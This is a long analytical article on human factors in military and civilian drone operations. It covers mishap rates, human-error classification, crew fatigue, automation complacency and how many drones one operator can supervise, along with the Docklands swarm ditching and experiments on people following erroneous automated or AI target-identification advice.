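*Birds of Prey*, a review of Predator crashes by Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007), quotes mishap rates up to 2003 of 32 per 100,000 hours for the Predator, 55 for the Army's Hunter and 334 for the Navy's Pioneer. The Air Force's overall Class A rate was slightly below 2. The Predator's rate was therefore at least 16 times the Air Force's overall rate, the Hunter's about 28 times and the Pioneer's about 170 times. An old claim that drones crash 50 times as often as crewed aircraft could come from combining these rates, but it is not accurate for any of the three drones.

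The comparison may also be uneven. A Pioneer cost about $650,000, so even a total loss fell below the cost threshold for Class A. The Pioneer's rate presumably includes accidents that the Air Force would not have counted as Class A.

The gap later narrowed, though not steadily:

| Period | Drone rate per 100,000 hours | Comparison | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2004–2006 | Predator, under 11 | Air Force overall, just under 2 | 6 |
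| Fiscal 2009 | Reaper, 15.75 | Air Force overall, 0.80 | 20 |
| Around 2011 | Air Force's large drones together, 3.8 | Fighters, 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

The Reaper's 2009 mishap rate comes from the Air Force Safety Center, and the overall rate comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2009 the Reaper was still a new aircraft with few flying hours. The F-16 fighter also crashed often at first, and Nullmeyer and colleagues found that the Predator's early rates were similar to the F-16's.

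The figure of 3.8 comes from *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, in which an Air Force analyst called it lower than the F-16's rate. Taranto puts the rate for fighters at only one to two, so the comparison depends on which fighters and years an analyst picks. Rates per hour also make aircraft with long flights look safer, because landings are risky and these aircraft land less often. A drone that flies for 20 hours lands once, while a fighter might land ten times in that many flight hours.

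Recent figures are patchy because the Air Force stopped updating its public Reaper data after fiscal 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) gives an average of 7.2 Class A mishaps a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, but the Safety Center's table lists 38 over those seven years, or 5.4 a year. On the rough assumption that the fleet flew about 300,000 hours a year, the rate was around 2 per 100,000 hours. The magazine reports three Class A mishaps involving Air Force drones in 2025 up to 5 August, but not the flying hours needed to work out a rate.

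For comparison, Army aviation averaged 0.84 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours from fiscal 2019 to 2023, according to the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center (2025). Crewed flying has not become steadily safer either. Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that the rate of severe accidents across the American military was 55 percent higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier. Per flight hour, a Reaper probably still has expensive accidents more often than the average military aircraft, but far less than 50 times as often.

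### How many mishaps involve human error

In the best-known count, Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force physician, and two colleagues used HFACS to classify 221 drone mishaps that occurred over ten years across the American services. They reported in 2006 that 60.2 percent involved human factors in operating the aircraft. Taranto notes that the share was 79 percent in the Air Force alone. Skill-based errors, such as slips with a control, were more common in the Air Force, and rule violations were more common in the Army, so Tvaryanas and his colleagues recommended different remedies for each service.

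Other analysts reached very different figures for the share of mishaps involving human error. Nullmeyer and colleagues list several, including the Defense Science Board's figure of 17 percent of drone mishaps and a Pentagon reliability study's figure of 16 percent of Predator system failures. The figures differ partly because the analysts counted different things. A reliability engineer looks for whatever stopped the system working, while an HFACS analyst may include a mishap in which an engine failed and the crew then handled the failure badly.

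*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the FAA, gives no combined total for the drones because their controls differed so much.

| Drone | Accidents | Involving human factors | How it landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 32 | 15 (47%) | A pilot beside the runway steered by sight |
| Pioneer | 239 | 68 (28%) | A pilot outside steered by sight |
| Shadow | 24 | 5 (21%) | Automatically |
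| Predator | 12 | 8 (67%) | A pilot at a console used the nose camera |

Landing errors accounted for 46 of the Pioneer's 68 human-factors accidents and 7 of the Hunter's 15. Pilots standing outside controlled these drones with a hand-held radio box like those used for model aircraft. When a drone flew towards them, they had to move the stick left to send it to their right, and vice versa. The Shadow's automatic landing system removed that problem, but the system failed in 6 of the 24 Shadow accidents.

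Many of the accident descriptions available to Williams were only a sentence long, and he relied partly on his own judgement to classify them. There were only 12 Predator accidents, so reclassifying one would have changed the share attributed to human factors by 8 percentage points.

Two years later, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) grouped accidents by the kind of control problem, including steering from outside, transfers of control, and automation that worked as designed in situations its designers had not foreseen. In one transfer accident, a crew sent a command to stop the engine of a crashed Shadow, but the drone's damaged antenna did not receive it. The station kept the command and sent it to the next Shadow it controlled, which also crashed. In a case much like the later Watchkeeper crashes, a Fire Scout helicopter drone hovering at 500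 feet shut down its engine because a faulty height reading indicated that it had landed.

Williams suggested linking control stations so that the receiving station's settings would have to match the sender's before a transfer. His report came out in April 2006, the same month that a mismatched lever caused the border-patrol drone to crash at Nogales. These cases show how control problems cause accidents, but Williams did not try to estimate how common each problem was.

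### Why the human share can rise as drones get safer

Nullmeyer and colleagues examined all 30 of the Air Force's Class A Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2006, with access to the confidential safety investigations as well as the public reports. Investigators had attributed six of the first 15 mishaps to operators, compared with 12 of the last 15. The review's figure of 80 percent refers to the last 15.

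Operator error made up a larger share of mishaps because fewer engines and other parts were failing, while crews made serious mistakes about as often as before. The overall mishap rate fell from 23 per 100,000 hours in 1997–2003 to just under 11 in 2004–2006. Multiplying each rate by the operators' share gives about nine operator-error mishaps per 100,000 hours in both periods. The rate of mishaps from equipment and maintenance fell from about 14 to 2.

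Investigators still named interface problems as a cause or major contributor in almost half of the later mishaps. They also cited missed checklist steps, poor teamwork, and crew members who concentrated on one thing and overlooked another.

The number of Predator crews had more than doubled, and many newcomers had little flying experience, so Nullmeyer and colleagues concentrated on better training. Two of the four researchers worked for training companies. That is no reason to distrust the counts, which came from Air Force investigators, but the same evidence would also have supported a stronger case for redesigning the station.

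The human share of mishaps can also rise because human error is causing more of them. According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, human error accounted for 40 percent of Shadow mishaps in fiscal 2019–2021, up from 17 percent in the previous three years. The rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled as flying hours fell, so human-error mishaps probably became more frequent per hour.

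### Two aircraft flown from the same station

The Predator and the larger, faster Reaper shared a control station, so Taranto could compare them as a natural experiment. If the aircraft mattered more than the station, crews should have made different kinds of mistakes with each aircraft.

He started with 149 mishaps from fiscal 2006 to 2011 and kept the 88 that investigators had coded for human error under HFACS, 69 involving Predators and 19 involving Reapers. He found no significant difference between the two aircraft in the broad types of human failure. The phase of flight did differ, with 68 percent of Reaper mishaps happening during landing, compared with 35 percent of Predator mishaps.

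Tvaryanas and Maupin (2013), in *Impact of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Type on Operations*, analysed the same 88 mishaps and also found no effect of aircraft type. They concluded that medical standards for drone pilots should depend mainly on the workplace on the ground. The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because they use the same data and Tvaryanas helped Taranto check the codes.

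The sample included only 19 Reapers, so the lack of a significant difference between the two aircraft is weak evidence that none existed. Investigators cited cognitive factors, such as misdirected attention, in 63 percent of the Reaper mishaps and 39 percent of the Predator mishaps, a large gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Tvaryanas and Maupin acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. Neither study could show how crews would have done with a better station, because every crew used the same one.

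Tvaryanas and Maupin also looked for links between types of error and the conditions behind them. When investigators had cited the "technological environment", which covers the design of the station, the odds that they had also cited a misperception were almost eight times as high (plausible range 2 to 31). A confusing display could well cause misperceptions, but some of the link may come from the coding, because the same investigators coded both the error and its background, using a scheme built on the idea that the two go together.

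Taranto tested how consistently people apply HFACS by having two specialists recode 12 of the mishaps. He measured agreement with kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the four broad tiers, the two specialists agreed perfectly with each other but scored only 0.53 against the original investigators. Taranto avoided the most detailed codes because earlier coders had agreed poorly on them. The percentage of mishaps attributed partly to "supervision" therefore depends to some extent on who did the coding.

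Many of these studies also count the same crashes. For example, *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) looks for patterns in 95 Predator mishaps and incidents from 1997 to 2005, and the Predator review covers almost all of that period.

### Fatigue, boredom and the workstation

Surveys can detect strain that has not led to a crash. Air Force researchers reported in 2006 that, in a small field study of Predator crews on rotating shifts, alertness and performance fell during a shift. Ninety-two percent of participants reported moderate to total boredom. Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed several dozen Predator crew members after a change to the shift schedule and reported in 2008 that fatigue had not clearly improved. About 40 percent of respondents rated their likelihood of falling asleep while operating an armed drone as moderate or high.

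A larger Air Force survey in 2010 and 2011 covered more than 800 drone operators. Forty-six percent of the Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress, which the Air Force linked mainly to long hours, changing shifts and too few staff. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, heard similar complaints in ten focus groups with drone pilots. It also found the Air Force had fewer pilots per round-the-clock patrol than the Air Force itself considered ideal.

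The results of any survey of this kind depend on who answers. If half a squadron replies, the other half may have been too tired to respond or too content to have anything to report, so the percentages could be too high or too low.

Fatigue is less prominent in accident files. In the data used by Tvaryanas and Maupin, investigators cited adverse physiological states, the HFACS category that includes fatigue, in only 10 of 88 mishaps. Tired crews may usually cope, but fatigue is also hard to prove after a crash, whereas a lever in the wrong position shows up in the recorded data.

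Crews' opinions of the interface are recorded mostly in individual complaints and interviews, which cannot show how many people agree. Williams relays one complaint that the Predator's keystrokes for controlling the lights were almost the same as those for cutting the engine. He also cites an analysis which found that switching off the autopilot took four menus and about seven seconds, and that the main flight display did not show whether the autopilot was on.

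Because drone crews sit at desks, Qaisar Waraich and colleagues argued in 2013 for applying ANSI/HFES 100, the American standard for computer workstations, to drone control stations. The standard covers equipment such as furniture, screens, keyboards and pointing devices, so it could make a long shift less tiring. It was not written for levers that can stop an engine, and greater comfort would not have helped the pilot at Syracuse tell two black handles apart.

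### Drones missing from the figures

Because mishap classes are based on cost, accidents involving the cheapest drones receive the least attention. A Shadow cost about $325,000 in the early 2000s, so by cost alone, destroying one was a Class B mishap before fiscal 2010 and a Class C mishap afterwards. A first-person-view drone costing a few hundred dollars falls far below the Class C minimum. Williams found that investigators also examined cheap drones less closely, and that the Army had until recently recorded drone accidents as vehicle accidents.

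The American military does not normally count an aircraft shot down by an enemy as a mishap, so the Reapers that the Houthis have destroyed do not raise its accident rate. Older records were less strict, and the Navy's list of 239 Pioneer mishaps included five caused by enemy action. Jamming makes combat losses harder to distinguish from accidents, because a drone that loses its radio link and crashes may have been attacked, badly flown or both. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Working out how often operators made mistakes would also require a breakdown of those losses by cause and a count of flights.

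## Experiments on monitoring automation and controlling several drones

Experiments can separate the effect of automation from everything else about a job, which crew surveys and mishap counts cannot do. Researchers can give similar people the same task with different automation, make the automation fail at a chosen moment and count how many people notice.

### The complacency experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main version, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

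For some participants, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group noticed roughly a third of the malfunctions the software missed, while those in the variable group noticed about four-fifths.

In the constant condition, some of the software missed many malfunctions and some missed few. People therefore seem to have checked less because the software behaved steadily, and not just because it performed well.

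In another version, participants only had to monitor, and they detected failures well however the software behaved. They could evidently recognise a failure when they looked for one. Detection suffered when participants had other work to do, as crews normally do when landing an airliner or taking over a drone.

"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. A person with two manual tasks and a fairly reliable automated monitor should sometimes look away from it, and will occasionally miss a failure through bad luck. Moray's objection bears more on whether the operator is to blame than on safety, since the failure goes unnoticed either way.

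*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that both experts and novices show complacency and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 to see what happens as software takes over more of a task. They treated a task as having four stages: collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more at a given stage or extended to a later one.

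For each experiment, the team ranked the versions by degree of automation and by a measure of how people performed, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
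| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked, but left them worse at taking over when it failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Results varied between experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

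The trade-off looked sharpest where software went from interpreting information to choosing the action, which resembles the step from a display that describes a radar track to one that recommends firing. In experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the scores were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for taking over. But only two of those experiments measured takeovers, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

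Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Crews worked through plant procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer help. During a routine test, a pressure-relief valve stuck open and the computer could not continue to the next step. Later disturbances in the plant involved the same valve again.

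More automation did not make the crews measurably worse at handling the fault, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose by the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

In reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pointed out in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a valve had failed, not the software guiding the crews. Software that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve but still leave them helpless when its instructions are wrong. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness questionnaire had crews identify which readings were important, not report what the readings were, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance and perhaps had too few crews.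 The operators had reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the complaint about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. This is a good response to that complaint, but it doesn't address the objection about the valve, which matters most for drones. A Reaper crew whose engine fails faces a different problem from the Watchkeeper crew at Boscombe Down, whose landing software was wrong. The nuclear experiment is good evidence against a universal rule that more automation makes people worse at handling trouble. It is still unclear, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge, whether skilled crews become worse at catching the automation's own mistakes.

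### What students at simulators leave open

Experiments also record mistakes that people recover from, which accident files usually omit. Researchers could randomly give half of a group the Reaper's matching black levers and the other half levers of different shapes, then count how often each half stopped the engine. With random assignment, a large difference would be hard to attribute to fatigue, training or a poor squadron.

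These results are hard to apply to real crews. A student may see many failures in a half-hour session, while an airline pilot may go years without one. Pilots could do worse than students because rare failures give them less reason to check, or better because they know their aircraft and have more at stake. A one-third detection rate in a desktop simulation therefore can't be used to estimate how often a Patriot crew would catch a false missile track.

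The failures in experiments also differ from those in accidents. Experimenters often make automation stop suddenly or miss a signal, which is easy to arrange and score. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle worked as designed, but in a mode the pilots had not noticed. In the Nevada Reaper crash, the autopilot masked the wrong throttle setting for almost an hour. Researchers on human-automation interaction widely agree that their experiments need more failures of this kind.

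### Long watches and slow links

Mary Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to reproducing the boredom of drone work in an experiment published in 2013. Thirty people each supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The software did most of the planning, and participants had to respond only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

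Participants spent almost half the time distracted. The person with the best score was attentive for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1 percent less despite being distracted for nearly a third of it. He looked back at the screen often enough to help the software when his help was needed.

Looking away therefore does less harm than one might expect when a job allows minutes for a response. Someone who glances at the screen every few minutes can keep a search going, but might respond too late in an emergency like the one in Africa, where the Reaper pilot had 18 seconds to restore power. A four-hour session with volunteers also cannot reproduce months of rotating night shifts.

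Research on delayed links began before modern drones. In the 1960s William Ferrell, at MIT, had people operate a remote mechanical hand that they saw respond only after a delay. They learned to make a small movement, stop, and wait to see the result before making another. This kept them accurate, but the work became slower as the delay grew. A pilot can use the same strategy with a hovering drone, but not with a Reaper near the runway, because a Reaper cannot stop in mid-air.

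A link that drops out and returns creates a different problem, because the pilot has to work out what the aircraft did in between. At Kanoya the link came back while the throttle was at idle, and the pilot had seconds to respond. Researchers could repeat that moment in a simulator with many crews, with and without a throttle that moved to match the automatic power setting. This would test the throttle design directly, whereas the accident board could only examine how one crew had responded.

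### How many drones one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can handle acceptably well. The usual formula, which the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out in 2003, uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with it.

**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

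Suppose a drone can search for 90 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes 30 seconds. While that drone works alone, the operator has time to instruct three others and then return to it. The formula gives 90 ÷ 30 + 1, or four drones.

Now suppose the operator needs another 15 seconds each time to find the right drone on the screen and remember what it was doing, while the drone waits. Each visit then takes 45 seconds, so the formula gives 90 ÷ 45 + 1, or three drones instead of four.

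Some researchers start from activity time instead. If activity time covers the whole cycle of instruction and independent work, which is 120 seconds here, dividing it by the 30 seconds of interaction also gives four.

Waiting can reduce capacity much further. Cummings and Paul Mitchell reported in 2008 that accounting for waiting time cut the predicted number of drones an operator could control in their simulation by up to 67 percent. Drones waited while the operator worked out what to do or dealt with other drones, but most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Even when the software prompted the operator for help only in exceptional cases, the predicted capacity fell by 36 percent.

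The formula also assumes that requests for help arrive one at a time. An operator may be able to manage four drones on average, but if all four need attention at once, the last waits at least 90 seconds. That delay may only waste fuel if the drone is circling a field, but it could be dangerous if the drone is drifting towards an airport.

A recent test gives a rough idea of how many drones one pilot can supervise. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six professional drone pilots to supervise simulated building inspections through a headset that showed the buildings and drones as a three-dimensional model. The drones mostly flew themselves, though a pilot could take over one at a time. The pilots maintained situation awareness with five to ten drones. With more, up to 15, they increasingly reacted to alerts instead of keeping track of the fleet.

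Six people are too few to establish a limit on how many drones one operator can supervise, and careful planning had made the missions fairly predictable. The change in how the pilots worked is more informative than the exact number. An operator who mainly reacts to alerts may appear to be supervising 15 drones, but depends on the software to detect which one has a problem.

### Commanding a swarm as a group

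The fan-out formula assumes that the operator deals with each vehicle separately. It stops working when one instruction covers many vehicles, because adding a drone may then add no interaction time. An operator who can manage four groups of 25 robots commands 100 robots, but the formula gives only the number of groups. A group of 250 might need no more instruction than a group of 25 until something goes wrong inside it.

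Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, describe the aim as "scale invariance", meaning that an operator can manage a swarm of any size because the display omits most details of individual robots. But operators may still need those details to diagnose a fault, and attending to individual robots brings back the workload that group commands had avoided.

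The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested group command in field trials with more than 100 ground and aerial robots. Each trial lasted several days in a mock town at a military training site, and later trials added more vehicles. According to Oregon State University, whose researchers measured the workload, the commander chose a "play" for the robots to carry out and could make small adjustments, much as a quarterback does in American football.

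The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final trial, the researchers also used body sensors and an algorithm that estimated overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold. Julie Adams, one of the researchers, says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time" and that the commander completed the missions. According to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, a later paper found that commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time in one particularly demanding trial.

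These results show that a trained person can direct a swarm of about 100 robots outside a laboratory. They are weaker evidence that the person can supervise every robot's actions, because an operator can complete a mission without noticing each mistake. Being overloaded 3 percent of the time could matter a great deal if it coincides with a decision to use force. The average also does not show when overload occurred, which matters because several robots failing together would raise the workload when the operator most needs to pay careful attention.

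#### When the swarm changes size

Real swarms shrink as robots break down and grow as others join. Hunt and colleagues studied the effect of these changes in two online experiments with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours crossing a map. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to say what colour it had been and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

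In one experiment, the swarm had between 4 and 20 drones and changed by at most two from clip to clip. In the other, it had between 8 and 24 and changed by up to 16. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. People generally found a given swarm size no harder, and sometimes easier, after a small increase than after no change. After a small decrease, their workload tended to stay the same or be higher, as if some of the effort from the larger swarm had carried over.

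When the number of drones changed by eight or more, those differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after large increases and improved somewhat after large decreases. The researchers suggest that a big change makes people start afresh, and that designers should add drones gradually where possible.

That advice is tentative because it rests on patterns in the averages from two experiments, with 16 and 18 people, and on a task that real software could do for operators. The researchers say operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling unfamiliar problems. Watching coloured dots for seven seconds is also weak evidence about a commander who has spent an hour building a picture of the mission and then loses a quarter of the swarm.

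### The drone show at Docklands

On 14 July 2023 a pilot launched 500 small drones for a light show over the harbour at Melbourne's Docklands, and 427 ended up in the water. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), each drone followed its own timed route and could come within about 1.5 metres of its neighbours. None had sensors to avoid the others, so preventing collisions depended on every drone keeping to its route and timing.

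The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots. The pilot measured winds of up to 14 knots before launch, but only at ground level, and told the copilot that they had not tested for gusts at the height of the show.

| Time | Swarm | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | | Commands the launch |
| About 18:30:40 | The control station shows 45 drones with errors. | |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts moving to the show area. Another 78 drones have shown position errors. | |
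| 18:31:43 | More than half the drones have errors. | Orders them to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | The repeated order reaches every connected drone. Several show autopilot failures. | |
| 18:31:55 | | Notices a drone flying away and has the copilot shut it down |
| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The station loses contact with almost 400 drones. | |

The wind had exceeded the limit soon after launch and reached more than twice the limit in the show area. The control station displayed the wind speed in the top right corner of the screen, calculated from how far the drones were tilting and how hard their motors were working. But it gave no alert when the wind passed the limit, and the pilot did not know the reading was there. A software update had added it a few months earlier, and the company had no procedure for checking that its pilots knew the new functions. The pilot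 told investigators that they would probably have stopped the show if they had seen the reading.

The pilot did not know the display existed, so failing to check it was not complacency. The software also gave the early errors a low priority. It marked out-of-position drones in blue, meaning the pilot should only monitor them. That makes sense for one drone drifting off its route, but more than 100 drifting together suggest a common cause, and the station had no warning that linked the errors and the wind.

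The accident also shows how group command can fail. A single order launched all 500 drones, but once they had different faults, no single order suited them all. Sending the whole swarm home would probably have caused collisions, so the pilot told the drones to hold position and tried to bring the worst affected back one by one. Even at five seconds each, dealing with 400 drones would have taken 33 minutes, longer than a drone could hover on a full battery.

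Before the launch, the pilot had been busy with work that the copilot normally did, including answering the client's questions. The pilot also needed a colleague's help by telephone to move the show's flight path away from a boat's mast. The copilot was the company's chief pilot but had flown only one show in more than six months. The ATSB concluded that the workload had affected the pilot's decisions and that the pilot was probably under pressure to go ahead.

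The operator has since required two approved pilots for every show, test flights to measure the wind, and predefined points at which to stop a launch. In the ATSB statement *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), chief commissioner Angus Mitchell stressed that pilots should know all the information their software can provide. The investigators recommended that the manufacturer, Damoda, add an active wind alert, which the company said was possible and under consideration.

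The 1993 experiment is a reason not to rely on training alone, because busy people missed failures even on displays they knew about. Adding an alert also carries a risk. In a simulated air-traffic task published in 2025, 192 people worked with software that highlighted possible collisions, software that resolved them, or both. When only the resolving software failed, people who also had working highlights noticed about 24 seconds sooner than those without them. When both failed, people were more likely to miss the problem than those who had never had highlights. A wind alert would very probably have helped at Docklands, but pilots who came to depend on it would need a way to tell whether it was working.

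Another large show went wrong over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, when 89 drones from a different manufacturer hit the water or the ground. The ATSB (2026) listed the accident partly as a data-link occurrence and expected to finish its investigation by the end of the year. It has not yet published a cause.

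## Experiments on trusting a machine's identification of a target

Software that labels targets can mislead its user in two ways. An officer who fires at a friendly jet because the screen marks it as hostile makes what psychologists call an error of commission, acting on bad advice. An officer who overlooks an approaching missile because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias, but experiments have found that training affects them differently.

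### Bad advice and missing advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early demonstration in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving circle on a computer screen while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that signalled events and indicated which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, and told everyone that the gauges and map were always right.

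In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of those six, while students without it missed 3 percent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65 percent of them, although checking the gauges or map would have revealed the mistakes.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. The aid raised their total score from about 84 correct responses to 89. An engineer who looked only at the totals would have correctly concluded that the aid helped, but might not have noticed how badly the students did when it failed.

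Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator test in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, these pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

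In a 2007 experiment by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, eighteen people in a simulated command post decided which friendly unit should fire at which enemy. Some versions of the software only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a choice. When the software was right 80 percent of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more in the versions that recommended a choice. When it was right only 60 percent of the time, its mistakes hurt accuracy in both kinds. The researchers advised designers who could not guarantee correct recommendations to let operators inspect the underlying data.

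### Nine thousand people and an unfamiliar aircraft

Most of these experiments were small and used American participants, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer.

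The researchers randomly varied three things about the recommendation:

- whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm
- whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it
- whether the recommendation was right or wrong

In some rounds participants got no recommendation and could not change their first answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI (a combination of factual knowledge, familiarity and experience), 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

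The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for the far end of the curve is limited because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The rate of switching also doesn't measure automation bias directly, because it includes people who were right to drop a wrong answer after good advice.

Many participants also had good reason to accept help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would have produced about 2.5. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after algorithmic advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got them all wrong. A description of extensive testing made people only about two percentage points more likely to switch.

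### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The study tested three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, because the Army wants fast decisions and most officers are not AI specialists. The second was that they would show less automation bias, because West Point teaches them about military technology and its limits. The third was that they would show less algorithm aversion, because the Army trains them to use decision aids.

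| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The results support the second hypothesis. After the researchers adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 percent lower than the public's. The plausible range was 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. These estimates are about twice the raw percentages, mainly because they exclude rounds in which the advice was correct.

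Cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when testing was unfinished (4.6 percent), while the public made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets.

The third hypothesis failed because cadets and the public had almost the same rate of algorithm aversion. However, that rate probably counts many sensible decisions as aversion. The number of rounds in the comparison is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it includes rounds where the algorithm agreed with the participant. Participants who kept a correct first answer in those rounds would then count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets were better at the task, so this would have inflated their rate more, and they may have been less averse than the public.

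Why the cadets followed bad advice less often is less clear. They may have learned to question AI at West Point, but they also identified aircraft much better during practice, and people who can do a task need advice less. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets completed the survey. Adjusting for practice scores and AI background helps, but it cannot replace an experiment that gives the training to only some cadets.

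Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The article's headline goes further than the evidence, because the study compared two existing groups and did not test a course of training.

### Military personnel who preferred human advice

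*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested people with more direct military experience. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close copy of an AI system used to recommend targets and asked participants to judge proposed strikes.

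Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was particularly large when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians or their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

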